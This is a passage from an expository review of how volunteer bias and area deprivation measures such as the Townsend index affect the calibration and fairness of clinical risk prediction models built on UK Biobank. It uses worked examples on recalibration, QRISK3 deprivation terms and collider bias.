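Training on healthy volunteers does the most obvious harm to predictions of absolute risk. Suppose a group of patients has a true ten-year risk of 12%, but those who joined the cohort have a risk of 8%. Doctors offer a preventive drug to anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A model that has learned perfectly from the volunteers will predict 8% for a typical patient in the group, so the doctor will not offer the drug, even though the patient's true risk is above the threshold. Among 1,000 such patients, the model will predict 80 cases of illness over ten years, but 120 will occur.

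A test on held-out volunteers would not reveal the problem, because their risk is 8% too.

Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not make a sample more representative. Chiolero describes a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that collected about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of people vaccinated against COVID-19 by 17 percentage points. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people a week came close to the official figure.

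If developers know the true risk in the group, the repair is simple. Many risk models add up a contribution from each predictor plus a constant, called the intercept, and convert the total into a probability. The total is on what statisticians call the logit scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, and a risk of 12% means odds of 12 to 88:

ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44

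ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −1.99

The difference is 0.45. Adding 0.45 to the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.57, which turns a prediction of 8% into 12%, one of 4% into about 6%, and one of 20% into about 28%. If risks vary a lot within the group, the shift needed to bring the average up to 12% is slightly larger. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so a doctor could make the same treatment decisions with the original model by offering the drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 6.6%.

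A developer cannot work out the 0.45 shift from the cohort, because the cohort contains only the people whose risk is 8%. The right shift may also differ between groups. Suppose a better-off group has a true risk of 6.6% and its volunteers have a risk of 6%, so that it needs a shift of only 0.10. A developer who knew only the national rate might apply a shift of 0.20 to everyone. That would raise the deprived group's prediction from 8% to 9.6%, still just under the threshold, and the better-off group's from 6% to 7.2%, which is too high. The model would be well calibrated on average, but the deprived group would still not get the drug.

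### Cancer in UK Biobank and in the country

The 2025 study *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* shows how large these shortfalls can be for real diseases. It followed 466,163 participants with no history of cancer when they joined, for a median of 12 years. The researchers used national rates to calculate each participant's probability of a cancer diagnosis over the same period, then added up these probabilities to get the expected number of cases. They expected 52,840 people with cancer and found 47,535, or 10% fewer.

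The gap was wider for women (0.85) than for men (0.95), and it varied widely by type of cancer. Of the 25 types in the study, 15 were clearly less common than expected, with ratios from 0.43 to 0.93. The shortfall was more than 30% for cervical, lung, head and neck, and oesophageal cancers. Prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% more common than expected. The researchers suspect that health-conscious men have more blood tests for prostate cancer, and that better-off people spend more time in the sun or have their moles checked more often.

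Some of the overall shortfall arises because the study excluded anyone who had already had cancer, while the national rates did not. But most cancer research in UK Biobank does the same, so its users face the same gap. Fry and colleagues left open whether the volunteers' health advantage would fade. The study partly answers this, since the advantage had not disappeared for cancer after twelve years.

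A model builder could not fix all this with one correction. Raising every predicted risk by a ninth, to correct for the overall ratio of 0.90, would barely help with lung cancer and would make predictions for prostate cancer worse. The researchers suggest using each cancer's own ratio to adjust predicted risks to national levels. They add, agreeing with Fry and colleagues, that relative risks, such as how much smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer, may still generalise.

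The ratio for all cancers rose with area deprivation, as measured by the Index of Multiple Deprivation. The researchers matched the national rates to participants only on year of birth, sex and age, so they compared people in deprived areas with the whole country rather than with other people in deprived areas. The ratios therefore don't show whether volunteers from deprived areas are more typical of their neighbours than volunteers from affluent areas are.

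This could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose that, for every 10 cancers in the average group of a given size and age, a deprived group has 11 and an affluent group has 9, and that volunteers everywhere get 10% fewer cancers than their neighbours. The deprived volunteers will then have 9.9 cancers and the affluent ones 8.1. Compared with the national 10, the ratios are 0.99 and 0.81, even though both groups of volunteers differ from their neighbours by the same 10%. A ratio close to 1 in a deprived group might therefore mean that its volunteers are typical, or that they are unusually healthy people from a high-risk area whose cancer rate happens to match the national average. Only rates broken down by deprivation could separate these explanations. A developer who used the published ratios to correct predictions for deprived patients could easily correct too little.

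The study also helps explain puzzling results from earlier tests. In UK Biobank, several lung and colorectal cancer models appeared to overestimate risk, and the prostate cancer model CanRisk-Prostate appeared to underestimate it. One would expect errors in these directions if the models were about right for the general population and the volunteers differed from it.

### Are the heart scores wrong, or the volunteers?

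The same problem arises with heart disease, where it is harder to solve. Kastrati and colleagues found that the three cardiovascular scores mostly predicted more disease than UK Biobank's participants went on to have, but SCORE2 predicted too little when they tested it on QRISK3's broader definition of cardiovascular disease. The mismatch grew with age and blood pressure, so a single shift in the intercept would not remove it.

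*External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* (Hughes, Yiu and Zhao, 2025) had already found much the same for QRISK3 and for an older American score, the Framingham Risk Score. The paper was mainly about people with psoriasis and arthritis, but it also tested the scores on participants without inflammatory disease. When QRISK3 gave these participants a risk of at least 20%, only 17.9% had an event within ten years. If the predictions had been accurate, at least 20% would have had one.

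A calibration test compares a score's predictions with what happened to a particular set of people, so a mismatch can come from the score or from who was tested. Suppose a score predicts that 10% of a group will have a heart attack or stroke, and 7% of that group in UK Biobank do. If the rate among similar people in the general population is 10%, the score is right and the volunteers are unusually healthy. If it is 7%, the volunteers are typical and the score is too high. The calibration chart would look the same in both cases, and also if the general-population rate were somewhere in between.

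Kastrati and colleagues discuss explanations of both kinds. One is that UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average. Over a similar length of follow-up, 2.7% of them had an event of the kind SCORE2 predicts, compared with 4.4% of the people in SCORE2's development data. The other is that QRISK3 and PREVENT drew on health records, where people with more health problems may be over-represented because they see doctors more often. That would make the scores too high for everyone else.

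The outcomes were also identified differently. Kastrati and colleagues identified heart disease in UK Biobank from participants' own reports, hospital records and death records. QRISK3's developers used records from general practice, which may include angina that never led to a hospital stay. Some participants probably also started taking statins after their first visit, which would have prevented some of the events the scores predicted.

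According to figures that Kastrati and colleagues collected, QRISK3 slightly underestimated risk when its developers tested it on other patients' general practice records. It predicted that 4.7% of women and 6.4% of men would have an event, but 5.8% of women and 7.5% of men did. QRISK3 was too low for these patients, who had not volunteered, but too high for UK Biobank's participants, which suggests that the participants are different or that UK Biobank records their illnesses differently. But the test used the same kind of records as the score's development, so any peculiarity of those records would affect both.

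The volunteers' good health cannot fully explain the errors either. If it did, every score should have predicted too much disease, but Hughes and colleagues found that another American score, the Reynolds Risk Score, tended to predict too little in the same cohort.

SCORE2's developers had used UK Biobank as one of their 45 data sources, so Kastrati and colleagues repeated the test with a version fitted without it. The results hardly changed, so the overlap is unlikely to have made the score look better than it is. The repeated test does not help determine whether the score or the cohort is closer to the patients in a doctor's surgery.

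Kastrati and colleagues write that the scores overestimate risk "in the general population", and suggest recalibrating them and perhaps revising the thresholds for treatment. Hughes and colleagues suggest instead that UK Biobank may be less useful for testing risk scores, because its participants are probably healthier than the patients doctors usually assess. The second interpretation is safer, because if the volunteers are unusually healthy, recalibrating QRISK3 to fit them would lower the predictions for everyone. Some patients with a true risk of 12% would then be given a prediction of 8% and no treatment.

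## What the Townsend index measures

Researchers who compare deprived and better-off UK Biobank participants usually sort them by a score for the area where they lived. Fry and colleagues compared participation rates this way, and Hanlon and colleagues adjusted for the Townsend index when they compared participants with Welsh patients. The index measures reasonably well how common certain kinds of hardship are in a small area, but it is a much weaker guide to any one person's circumstances.

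### Four percentages and a sum

The index comes from Townsend, Phillimore and Beattie (1988), in *Health and Deprivation*, a book about unequal health in the north of England. They wanted to know how far material deprivation could explain the differences between communities. Their index combines four census percentages for an area:

- unemployed people, as a share of everyone working or looking for work (U)
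- households without a car or van (C)
- households that do not own their home (H)
- overcrowded households, meaning those with more people than rooms (O)

Yousaf and Bonsall (2017), in *UK Townsend Deprivation Scores from 2011 census data*, set out the calculation:

Townsend score = z(ln(U + 1)) + z(C) + z(H) + z(ln(O + 1))

Here z is the number of standard deviations an area is above or below the average for all areas. Unemployment and overcrowding are low in most areas and very high in a few, and taking logarithms stops those few from dominating. Adding 1 first avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

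In an invented example, an area has 9% unemployment, and 40% of its households have no car, 50% do not own their home and 7% are overcrowded. The national figures in the example are also invented.

| | Area | Value used | National mean | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 9% | ln 10 = 2.303 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| No car | 40% | 40 | 25 | 18 | 0.83 |
| Not home owners | 50% | 50 | 33 | 22 | 0.77 |
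| Overcrowded | 7% | ln 8 = 2.079 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The total is about 4.0. The average area scores 0, so this one is clearly more deprived than average.

Because of the logarithm, a rise of three percentage points in unemployment raises the score more where unemployment is low. With these figures, a rise from 2% to 5% adds 1.39 to the score, compared with 0.42 for a rise from 12% to 15%.

The average Townsend score is 0 at every census, even if the whole country has become poorer or richer since the last one. To compare two censuses, researchers have to pool the areas from both and standardise them together. Yousaf and Bonsall did this for the smallest census areas and found that the median score rose from −0.83 in 2001 to −0.35 in 2011, which means more deprivation.

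The index has a strong record as a description of places. *Widening inequality of health in northern England, 1981-91* (Phillimore, Beattie and Townsend, 1994) ranked 678 electoral wards by deprivation and by death rates under the age of 65. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. It had been 0.69 with only three years of deaths, because small rural wards had too few deaths for a reliable rate. None of the index's four components measures health, so the correlation doesn't result from how the index is constructed.

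### From a postcode to a participant

UK Biobank gives each participant the Townsend score of the output area containing their postcode, calculated from the last census before they joined. Output areas are the smallest census areas, with about 125 households and 309 people on average. Participants joined between 2006 and 2010, so their scores came from the 2001 census and were already five to nine years old.

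The score recorded at recruitment is not updated when people move. A nurse who joined in 2008 while renting in a poor part of Leeds, then bought a house in a prosperous village in 2012, keeps the Leeds score. Someone who moved to the same Leeds street a month before joining has the same score as a neighbour who was born there.

An area's deprivation also changes, though usually slowly. Phillimore and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the wards' deprivation rankings in 1981 and 1991. Of the 136 wards in the poorest fifth in 1981, only 19 had left it by 1991.

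Output areas are much smaller than wards, however, so a few households can shift an output area's score. In an area of 125 households, nine overcrowded ones make up 7.2%. If smaller households replaced three of them, the figure would drop to 4.8%, and the Townsend score would fall by half a point using the invented national figures above. Such shifts should mostly cancel out in a comparison of thousands of people, but they are another reason not to read much into one participant's score.

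UK LLC's *Townsend Deprivation Index* (2025), a newer version, provides scores for output areas in England and Wales from the 2021 census, but not for Scotland. Comparing an area's 2001 and 2021 scores would not show whether it had become poorer, because the zero point is set separately for each census.

### Carstairs and the Index of Multiple Deprivation

The Carstairs index also uses overcrowding and car ownership, but it counts unemployment only among men and uses low social class, judged by occupation, instead of home ownership. Yousaf and Bonsall preferred Townsend because the definition of social class had changed between censuses, and because men's jobs have become a less reliable guide to household income as more women work. But Carstairs has the advantage of not treating every tenant as deprived.

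The Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD) is broader than the Townsend index. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) combines seven domains. Income and employment count for 22.5% each, education and health for 13.5% each, and crime, barriers to housing and services, and living environment for 9.3% each. Most of the data come from administrative records, such as benefit claims and hospital admissions, so the index can be more up to date than a census held every ten years. Its areas are also larger than census output areas. England's 33,755 IMD areas had an average of 1,674 people in 2021, compared with 316 for output areas, according to the ministry's *IoD 2025 Rural Report* (2025).

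Statisticians combine the domains by ranking areas on each one and then stretching the ranks so that the most deprived tenth of areas fills the upper half of a scale from 0 to 100. This spreads out the scores of very deprived areas but leaves those of less deprived areas close together. The ministry advises using ranks or tenths rather than the overall scores, and warns that even ranks do not show how much more deprived one area is than another.

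Townsend has a practical advantage in a cohort that covers three nations because researchers can calculate it the same way in each. England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland each publish their own multiple deprivation index, with different indicators, dates and area sizes. There is no UK-wide version, although the ministry is gathering data for one. UK Biobank has linked participants' addresses to the English indices of 2007 and 2010 and the Welsh ones of 2008 and 2011. The English and Welsh scores are on different scales, so a developer who put them in one column would wrongly treat a 30 in Bristol as equivalent to a 30 in Cardiff.

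Comparisons over time are difficult too, because a change in the indicators can change an area's rank even if living conditions there stay the same. According to *English indices of deprivation 2025*, the number of indicators rose from 39 in 2019 to 55, of which 20 are new and 14 significantly modified.

Using the IMD in health research is also partly circular. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *ID 2025 Research Report* (2025), the health domain includes deaths before 75, emergency hospital stays and disability benefits. If a researcher finds that people in areas with high IMD scores die early, that is partly because early deaths raise the score.

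Removing the health domain reduces the influence of illness but does not eliminate it, because the employment domain also counts people who cannot work because of sickness or disability. Townsend's unemployment figure covers only people who are working or looking for work, so it excludes those too ill to look for a job. Poor health can still raise a Townsend score indirectly, for example if people lose their homes or cars because of illness.

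The circularity is a serious flaw in a study of whether poverty causes illness. In a forecast, though, an area's death rate might be useful information, provided it comes from before the forecast period. Attaching the 2025 index to people who joined in 2008 would give the model data on deaths from the period it was supposed to predict.

### Two neighbours, one score

Half the households in the invented area own their home, 60% have a car, and 91% of the people in the labour market have a job. Suppose a retired head teacher there owns a house and two cars, and an unemployed man rents a room next door. Both are given the area's Townsend score of 4.0. Concluding that either person is deprived because the area is deprived would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from an average for their group.

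The ministry warns that its own index is unsuitable for targeting individuals, because many people in highly deprived areas are not deprived and many deprived people live in the least deprived areas.

A simple example shows how a risk prediction can go wrong. Suppose poor people have a ten-year risk of 12% and everyone else has a risk of 6%, wherever they live. Half of Northside's residents are poor, compared with a tenth of Southside's.

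| | Poor residents | Average risk | True risk if poor | True risk if not poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 50% | 9.0% | 12% | 6% |
| Southside | 10% | 6.6% | 12% | 6% |

A model given only a person's area would predict a risk of 9% for everyone in Northside and 6.6% for everyone in Southside. These predictions would be right on average, but the model would predict little more than half the true risk for a poor person in Southside and one and a half times the true risk for a better-off person in Northside. Comparing areas also makes poverty look less harmful than it is, because risk in Northside is only 1.36 times that in Southside, while being poor doubles a person's risk.

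Area scores often don't match people's actual circumstances. More than a third of UK Biobank's participants in the most deprived areas own their homes. Rural areas also have the opposite mismatch, with deprived people living in neighbourhoods that aren't ranked among the most deprived. *Key findings statistical digest of rural England* reports that only 1% of England's rural population lives in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, compared with 12% of the urban population. Yet 10.3% of all income-deprived people live in rural areas, according to 2025 data cited in Plymouth Marjon University's *Progress and persistent gaps*.

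It is harder to establish how much of the link between area deprivation and disease comes from the area itself. In *Neighbourhood deprivation and cardiometabolic outcomes in the UK Biobank*, Tamura, Deng and colleagues (2025) followed 261,954 participants who were free of major disease when they joined. The researchers divided participants into quarters by a census-based neighbourhood score, which appears to be the Townsend index. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index and smoking, people in the most deprived quarter died at 1.31 times the rate of those in the least deprived. The ratio for strokes and related diseases was 1.34.

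Tamura and colleagues did not adjust for participants' own income or education, so their result could reflect participants' own poverty, the effects of where they live, or both. Northside had a ratio of 1.36 even though the area itself made no difference to anyone's risk. A study that included household income, education and area score together would better separate these explanations, but some of the apparent area effect could still come from personal hardship the questionnaire missed, such as debt.

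They also report that the association appeared among White participants but not Black or Asian ones. The evidence for a difference is weak. Only 92 Black participants in the analysis died, and the estimated ratio was 1.16 (95% interval 0.36 to 3.70). Among Asian participants, with 110 deaths, it was 0.87 (0.50 to 1.53). Both intervals include 1.31, so area deprivation could matter just as much in these groups.

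### Cars in Kensington and in the countryside

Townsend's ingredients do not mean the same thing everywhere. Yousaf and Bonsall calculated scores for whole local authorities from the 2011 census, including these three:

| | No car | Not home owners | Overcrowded | Unemployed | Townsend score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kensington and Chelsea | 3.35 | 3.25 | 1.85 | 0.27 | 8.72 |
| Barking and Dagenham | 1.70 | 2.06 | 3.17 | 2.08 | 9.01 |
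| Derry | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 2.54 | 5.49 |

Kensington and Chelsea, which contains some of the most expensive housing in Britain, has almost the same Townsend score as Barking and Dagenham and a much higher one than Derry. The borough's unemployment rate is close to the national average. About three quarters of its score comes from households that have no car or do not own their home, and many well-paid people in central London rent a flat and use the Underground instead of a car.

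The high score still reflects some real deprivation. Overcrowding in Kensington and Chelsea is also well above average, and a borough can have many poor residents as well as many rich ones. The 2025 indices rank two other inner London boroughs, Tower Hamlets and Hackney, as the worst in England for income deprivation among children. But the choice of index strongly affects which places look most deprived. Church Street in central London was the most deprived ward in Yousaf and Bonsall's 2011 Townsend scores, while seven of the ten most deprived neighbourhoods in the 2025 IMD are in Blackpool and none is in London. The dates and area sizes differ, but the indices' treatment of cars and renting probably explains part of the difference.

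In the countryside, the index understates deprivation instead. The Week's *How rural poverty is getting worse across the UK* explains that even poorer households there need a car. If 10% of households in the invented area had no car, rather than 40%, its score would fall from 4.0 to 2.3 with no change in jobs or housing. A family that cuts back on heating to keep a car makes its village look less deprived. The Week directs this criticism at deprivation indices in general, but the 2025 English IMD uses travel times to shops, schools, hospitals and jobs instead of counting cars.

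UK Biobank recruited mostly around towns and cities, so the London problem probably affects more of its participants than the rural one. A researcher could check for the London problem by repeating an analysis without the London participants, or by looking at the household incomes of participants with high Townsend scores. The dementia score ITU-DESC uses the number of vehicles in a participant's own household. This avoids the ecological fallacy but not the London problem, because a household without a car may be poor or may be a well-off one in Kensington.

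### The most deprived fifth of what?

Researchers often divide participants into fifths by Townsend score and call the highest-scoring fifth "most deprived". If they calculate the cutoffs from the cohort itself, that group is the most deprived fifth of the volunteers. UK Biobank's average score is −1.29, well below the national average of 0, so the cutoffs between its fifths are lower than the national ones.

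UK Biobank publishes the Townsend scores that divide its participants into tenths. Yousaf and Bonsall give two sets of scores that divide all UK wards in 2011 into fifths, one with equal numbers of wards in each fifth and the other with equal numbers of people.

| Boundary | UK Biobank participants | UK wards, equal numbers of wards | UK wards, equal numbers of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between first (least deprived) and second fifth | −3.93 | −3.09 | −2.42 |
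| Between second and third | −2.76 | −1.69 | −0.44 |
| Between third and fourth | −1.30 | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| Between fourth and fifth (most deprived) | 1.35 | 2.87 | 4.74 |

A participant with a score of 1.5 is in the most deprived fifth of the cohort. Nationally, the same score falls in the second most deprived fifth of wards, or in the middle fifth if wards are grouped so that each fifth contains the same number of people.

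This comparison is approximate because UK Biobank's scores describe output areas in 2001. A score of 1.5 does not represent exactly the same level of hardship on both scales. An exact comparison would require cut points from the 2001 census output areas.

The last two columns differ because deprived wards tend to have more residents. In Phillimore and colleagues' study, the poorest fifth of wards contained 28% of the region's people in 1991 and the richest fifth 15%. The national average of 0 gives every area equal weight, so when areas differ in population, the average person can live in an area with a higher score. Output areas are more equal in population than wards, so this should be a smaller problem for UK Biobank's scores.

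Tamura and colleagues' groups were similar in size, which suggests that they too divided the cohort into quarters rather than using national cut-offs. In UK Biobank as a whole, the most deprived quarter begins at a Townsend score between −0.15 and 1.35. A group that starts there includes people from areas close to the national average. The death rate rose mainly at the deprived end (the ratios for the second, third and fourth quarters were 1.00, 1.08 and 1.31), so a group limited to nationally deprived areas would probably have shown a larger gap in death rates.

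Dividing a cohort into equal groups by deprivation is convenient, and it does no harm if the aim is only to see whether risk rises with deprivation. But a developer who reports that a model works well in "the most deprived fifth" should say whether that means a fifth of the cohort or of the national population. The phrase ordinarily means the national fifth, but using national cut points leaves fewer participants in the group.

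### Turning an area score into an income

In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (October 2026), Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues converted the Townsend score into a measure of personal income. They wanted to find the kinds of people whom PREVENT, the American heart risk score, ranks less accurately. They calculated a separate AUC around each person, giving more weight to people with similar characteristics, and trained a second model to predict where that AUC would be low.

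Their sample was 17,748 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a United States survey. They trained the second model on 70% of them, tested it on the rest, and then applied it to 355,122 UK Biobank participants. One of its inputs was the poverty–income ratio, which is a family's income divided by the official US poverty line for a family of that size. A ratio of 1 means an income exactly at the line. For UK Biobank, Ren and colleagues calculated the ratio from the Townsend score, T:

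- if T is 3 or more, ratio = (11 − T) / 8
- if T is below 3, ratio = (5.315 − T) / 2.315

The formula converts Townsend scores to incomes using two straight lines that join three points. The highest score in the cohort, 11, becomes an income of zero, a score of 3 becomes the US poverty line, and the lowest score, −6.26, becomes five times the poverty line, the top of the income scale.

The formula would give everyone in the invented area with a score of 4.0 a ratio of about 0.88. The retired head teacher with two cars and the unemployed man next door would therefore both count as living below the US poverty line. UK Biobank's published deciles imply that roughly 12% of participants have a score above 3, and the formula would place all of them below the line.

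The conversion assumes that everyone in an output area has the same income relative to their needs. It also assumes that a score based on car ownership, housing tenure, overcrowding and unemployment tracks income equally well in Kensington and in a Welsh village. Finally, it treats a British area score from 2001 as equivalent to an American family's income, despite differences in prices, benefits and the cost of health care.

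The formula also assumes that estimated income falls in a straight line on each side of a Townsend score of 3. Each extra point lowers it by 0.43 of the poverty line below 3, but by only 0.125 above 3. A move from −3 to −2 therefore lowers estimated income more than three times as much as a move from 4 to 5. Yet Townsend is poor at measuring affluence, because an area gets the lowest possible score once nobody in it is unemployed, overcrowded, renting or without a car. A street of modest bungalows and a street of mansions could both get that score, and the formula would give both an income of five times the poverty line.

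The average UK Biobank score converts to a ratio of 2.85, close to the NHANES average of 2.8. This agreement is not evidence that the conversion assigned low incomes to the right people, because shuffling the incomes at random among the participants would give the same average.

Ren and colleagues' main result may well still hold. Their model divided UK Biobank into two halves, in which PREVENT had AUCs of 0.761 and 0.708, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Age, sex, blood pressure treatment, smoking and statin use contributed most to the division, and none of these depends on the Townsend score. They also found that a low poverty–income ratio was associated with poorer ranking, but this finding comes from NHANES, which bases the ratio on each family's reported income. The UK Biobank test cannot confirm it for poor people in Britain, because the model did not use their incomes.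 UK Biobank did ask participants about household income, and repeating the analysis with those answers would be a better test.

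## Deprivation as predictor, adjustment or test variable

Researchers can use Townsend scores in three ways. As a predictor, the score raises or lowers the risk that a model estimates for a patient. As an adjustment, it lets researchers compare people from similarly deprived areas while studying something else, such as whether night shifts cause heart disease. As a test variable, it divides a test group so that developers can check whether predictions are as accurate in poor areas as in rich ones.

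Using deprivation as a predictor, an adjustment or a test variable does not accomplish the other two tasks. A study of night shifts can adjust for deprivation without giving doctors a way to predict a patient's risk. A model that includes the Townsend score can still be inaccurate in deprived areas, and developers can test any model there, whether or not it includes that score. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, made Townsend a predictor in the cardiovascular risk score QRISK3, but they describe testing it in groups defined by age, ethnicity and existing disease, not deprivation.

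### What a postcode does to a heart risk score

QRISK3 looks up the Townsend score for a patient's postcode and combines it with age, blood pressure, smoking and other predictors. ClinRisk (2017), the company behind the score, has published the code. The formula for ten-year risk is:

risk = 1 − S^exp(a)

For women, S is 0.989, the probability that a woman of about 43 with average measurements and none of the listed risk factors will stay free of heart disease and stroke for ten years. The term *a* is the sum of the contributions from a patient's characteristics. At about age 43, each Townsend point adds 0.077 to this sum for a woman and 0.033 for a man.

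Adding to the sum multiplies the hazard, which is the rate at which people who are still free of the disease develop it. Five Townsend points multiply a woman's hazard by 1.47 and a man's by 1.18. The effect shrinks with age, because the code also contains terms that combine age with deprivation. These are the hazard ratios it implies for a difference of eight points:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
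| 40 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 70 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

An eight-point gap in deprivation score is realistic. In *Socioeconomic differences in the prevalence, treatment and control of major cardiometabolic risk*, Kelly, Harris and colleagues (2026) sorted UK Biobank participants into fifths using national cut points. The median score was −4.0 in the least deprived fifth and 4.2 in the most deprived.

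For a woman of 60, the coefficient is about 0.05 per point of Townsend score, so a score eight points higher multiplies her hazard by e^(8 × 0.05) = e^0.4 = 1.49. The table below applies this to women in two areas, with Townsend scores of −3 and 5. The first column gives the risk predicted from everything except deprivation, which is also the risk in an area with a score of 1, halfway between the two. Doctors offer a statin when the predicted risk reaches 10%.

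| Risk without a Townsend term | With the term, score −3 | With the term, score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 8.5% | 7.0% | **10.3%** |
| 11.0% | 9.1% | **13.3%** |
| 14.0% | **11.6%** | **16.8%** |

Without the deprivation term, neither woman in the second row gets the statin and both women in the third row do. With it, the woman from the deprived area gets the statin in both rows, and the woman from the affluent area gets it in neither. In effect, the term replaces a single 10% threshold for risk calculated from the other factors with thresholds of about 8.3% in the deprived area and 12.1% in the affluent one.

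The published formula gives much the same result for a specific set of measurements. A White, non-smoking woman of 60 with a body mass index of 25.4, systolic blood pressure of 150, a cholesterol ratio of 5 and no relevant illness has a predicted risk of 6.9% at a Townsend score of −3 and 10.2% at a score of 5.

If developers refitted the whole model without deprivation, fewer people would cross the threshold than the table suggests, because smoking and other predictors that are more common in poor areas would take over some of its effect. But sometimes people keep the existing model and set the deprivation term to zero. A Dutch study, *Transmural collaborative care model for the review of antipsychotics*, did this because the researchers had no Townsend scores for their patients. For the woman with a 10.2% risk, this would lower the estimate to 8.0%.

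Hippisley-Cox and colleagues excluded 31,433 people from the development data because their Townsend scores were missing. They explain that most missing scores occur because someone has moved into a newly built house or has no permanent home. The homeless patients among those excluded may have been more deprived than anyone included.

### Deprivation terms in UK Biobank models

UKBDRS, one of the dementia scores that Kavaklı and Tek compared with their own, also uses the Townsend index. Anatürk, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a dementia risk score in the UK Biobank*, began with 28 candidate predictors and kept 11. These include living in one of the most deprived areas, which multiplies the hazard of dementia by 1.26 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.37). That would raise a 14-year risk of 5% to about 6.2%, roughly the same effect as being 1.3 years older.

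A yes-or-no deprivation term treats everyone on the same side of its cutoff alike, whereas in QRISK3 every point on the Townsend scale changes the predicted risk. *Socioeconomic Deprivation, Genetic Risk, and Incident Dementia* gives some support for using a yes-or-no term for dementia. In UK Biobank participants aged 60 and over, it found no significant differences in dementia risk among the four less deprived fifths.

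With all 11 predictors, UKBDRS had an AUC of 0.80 in its test group, compared with 0.77 for age alone, so deprivation can have added very little to the AUC. That small gain is a poor reason to drop deprivation, because the AUC averages over everyone and most people do not live in very deprived areas. For those who do, the deprivation term raises the predicted risk by about a quarter.

Anatürk and colleagues also tested UKBDRS in Whitehall II, where its AUC was 0.77. This is a weak test of a deprivation term because everyone in Whitehall II was a civil servant when recruited in 1985. The researchers note that both UK Biobank and Whitehall II participants are healthier and less deprived than the general population, and they want more diverse tests before anyone uses the score widely.

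Some machine-learning studies report how heavily a model relies on the Townsend score, often using SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the variables that produced it. In *Prediction of Depression in Women With Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Fatty Liver Disease*, a UK Biobank study, Townsend had the second-highest average SHAP value, behind red blood cell count and ahead of grip strength. The model might still lose little accuracy without the score, since other variables might replace it. The ranking also doesn't show that moving to a richer area would prevent depression.

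Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) modelled falls using routine records from 220,341 patients in and around Edinburgh instead of data from volunteers. They used SHAP values from a machine-learning model to decide which variables a simpler statistical model should keep and in what form. Their method discarded 15 of 59 candidate variables but kept area deprivation, and recommended fitting it with a curve instead of a straight line. All the recommended changes together raised the simpler model's concordance index, a measure related to the AUC, from 0.715 to 0.719. The gain from the deprivation curve alone must be tiny, though again this is little evidence about predictions for the poorest patients.

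### What adjusting for deprivation does

In a study of night shifts and heart disease, deprivation is an adjustment variable. Night workers may live in poorer areas, where heart disease is more common for other reasons, so the researchers compare night and day workers with similar Townsend scores. They are interested only in the coefficient for night shifts.

Adjusting for an area score such as Townsend removes only part of the difference in people's circumstances. Kelly and colleagues found that Townsend fifths had a correlation of only 0.22 with household income and 0.09 with education. In the most deprived fifth, 44% of participants who reported an income had less than £18,000 a year, but 14% had at least £52,000. Night and day workers with identical Townsend scores could still have very different incomes, so researchers comparing them might attribute the effects of low pay to night shifts.

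QRISK3's Townsend term measures the extra risk in deprived areas after adjusting for smoking, blood pressure and diabetes. If poverty leads people to smoke, the resulting harm is included in the smoking term instead. The Townsend term is useful for prediction, but it would understate the total effect of poverty on heart disease.

### Why controls do not cure selection

UK Biobank's participants come disproportionately from affluent areas, but controlling for Townsend deprivation does not necessarily correct for selective volunteering. Van Alten and colleagues warn that controlling for the variables that influenced participation is not valid when participation is a collider, and they recommend weighting participants instead.

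For example, a cohort study might invite 20,000 people, all from areas with the same Townsend score. Half are physically inactive, and inactive people are twice as likely to have early heart disease.

| | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Invited and have early heart disease | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Healthy people who join | 320 of 8,000 (4%) | 720 of 9,000 (8%) |
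| People with heart disease who join | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Participants with heart disease | 20 of 340 (5.9%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

Among participants with the same Townsend score, inactivity hardly seems to matter. Adjusting for Townsend cannot remove this bias, because the score doesn't vary within the group. The bias comes from how illness affected who joined from that group.

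Controlling for the variables that drive participation works if, among people who are alike on those variables, joining is unrelated to the disease. For example, if 4% of inactive people and 8% of active people had joined regardless of their health, the cohort would have shown the correct figures, 20% and 10%. That condition is hard to believe in UK Biobank, because people in poor health were so much less likely to join.

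Controlling for deprivation can also create a false association. Education affects where people can afford to live, and so does illness, for instance when someone loses a job and has to move somewhere cheaper. In the next example, graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be ill, and the data include everyone, so volunteering doesn't affect the result.

| | Graduates who are ill | Non-graduates who are ill |
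|---|---|---|
| Deprived areas | 400 of 800 (50%) | 700 of 2,300 (30%) |
| Other areas | 600 of 4,200 (14%) | 300 of 2,700 (11%) |
| All areas | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) |

A researcher who adjusted for area would find that graduates are more often ill in both kinds of area, and might conclude that education is bad for health. This happens because few healthy graduates live in deprived areas, so the graduates who do live there are often there because of illness. Area deprivation is a collider here, as participation was in the previous example.

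The 50% is still correct as a prediction. In this example, half of graduates from deprived areas are ill, so a model given both facts about a person should predict a 50% chance of illness. An adjustment that misleads a researcher about causes can still make predictions more accurate.

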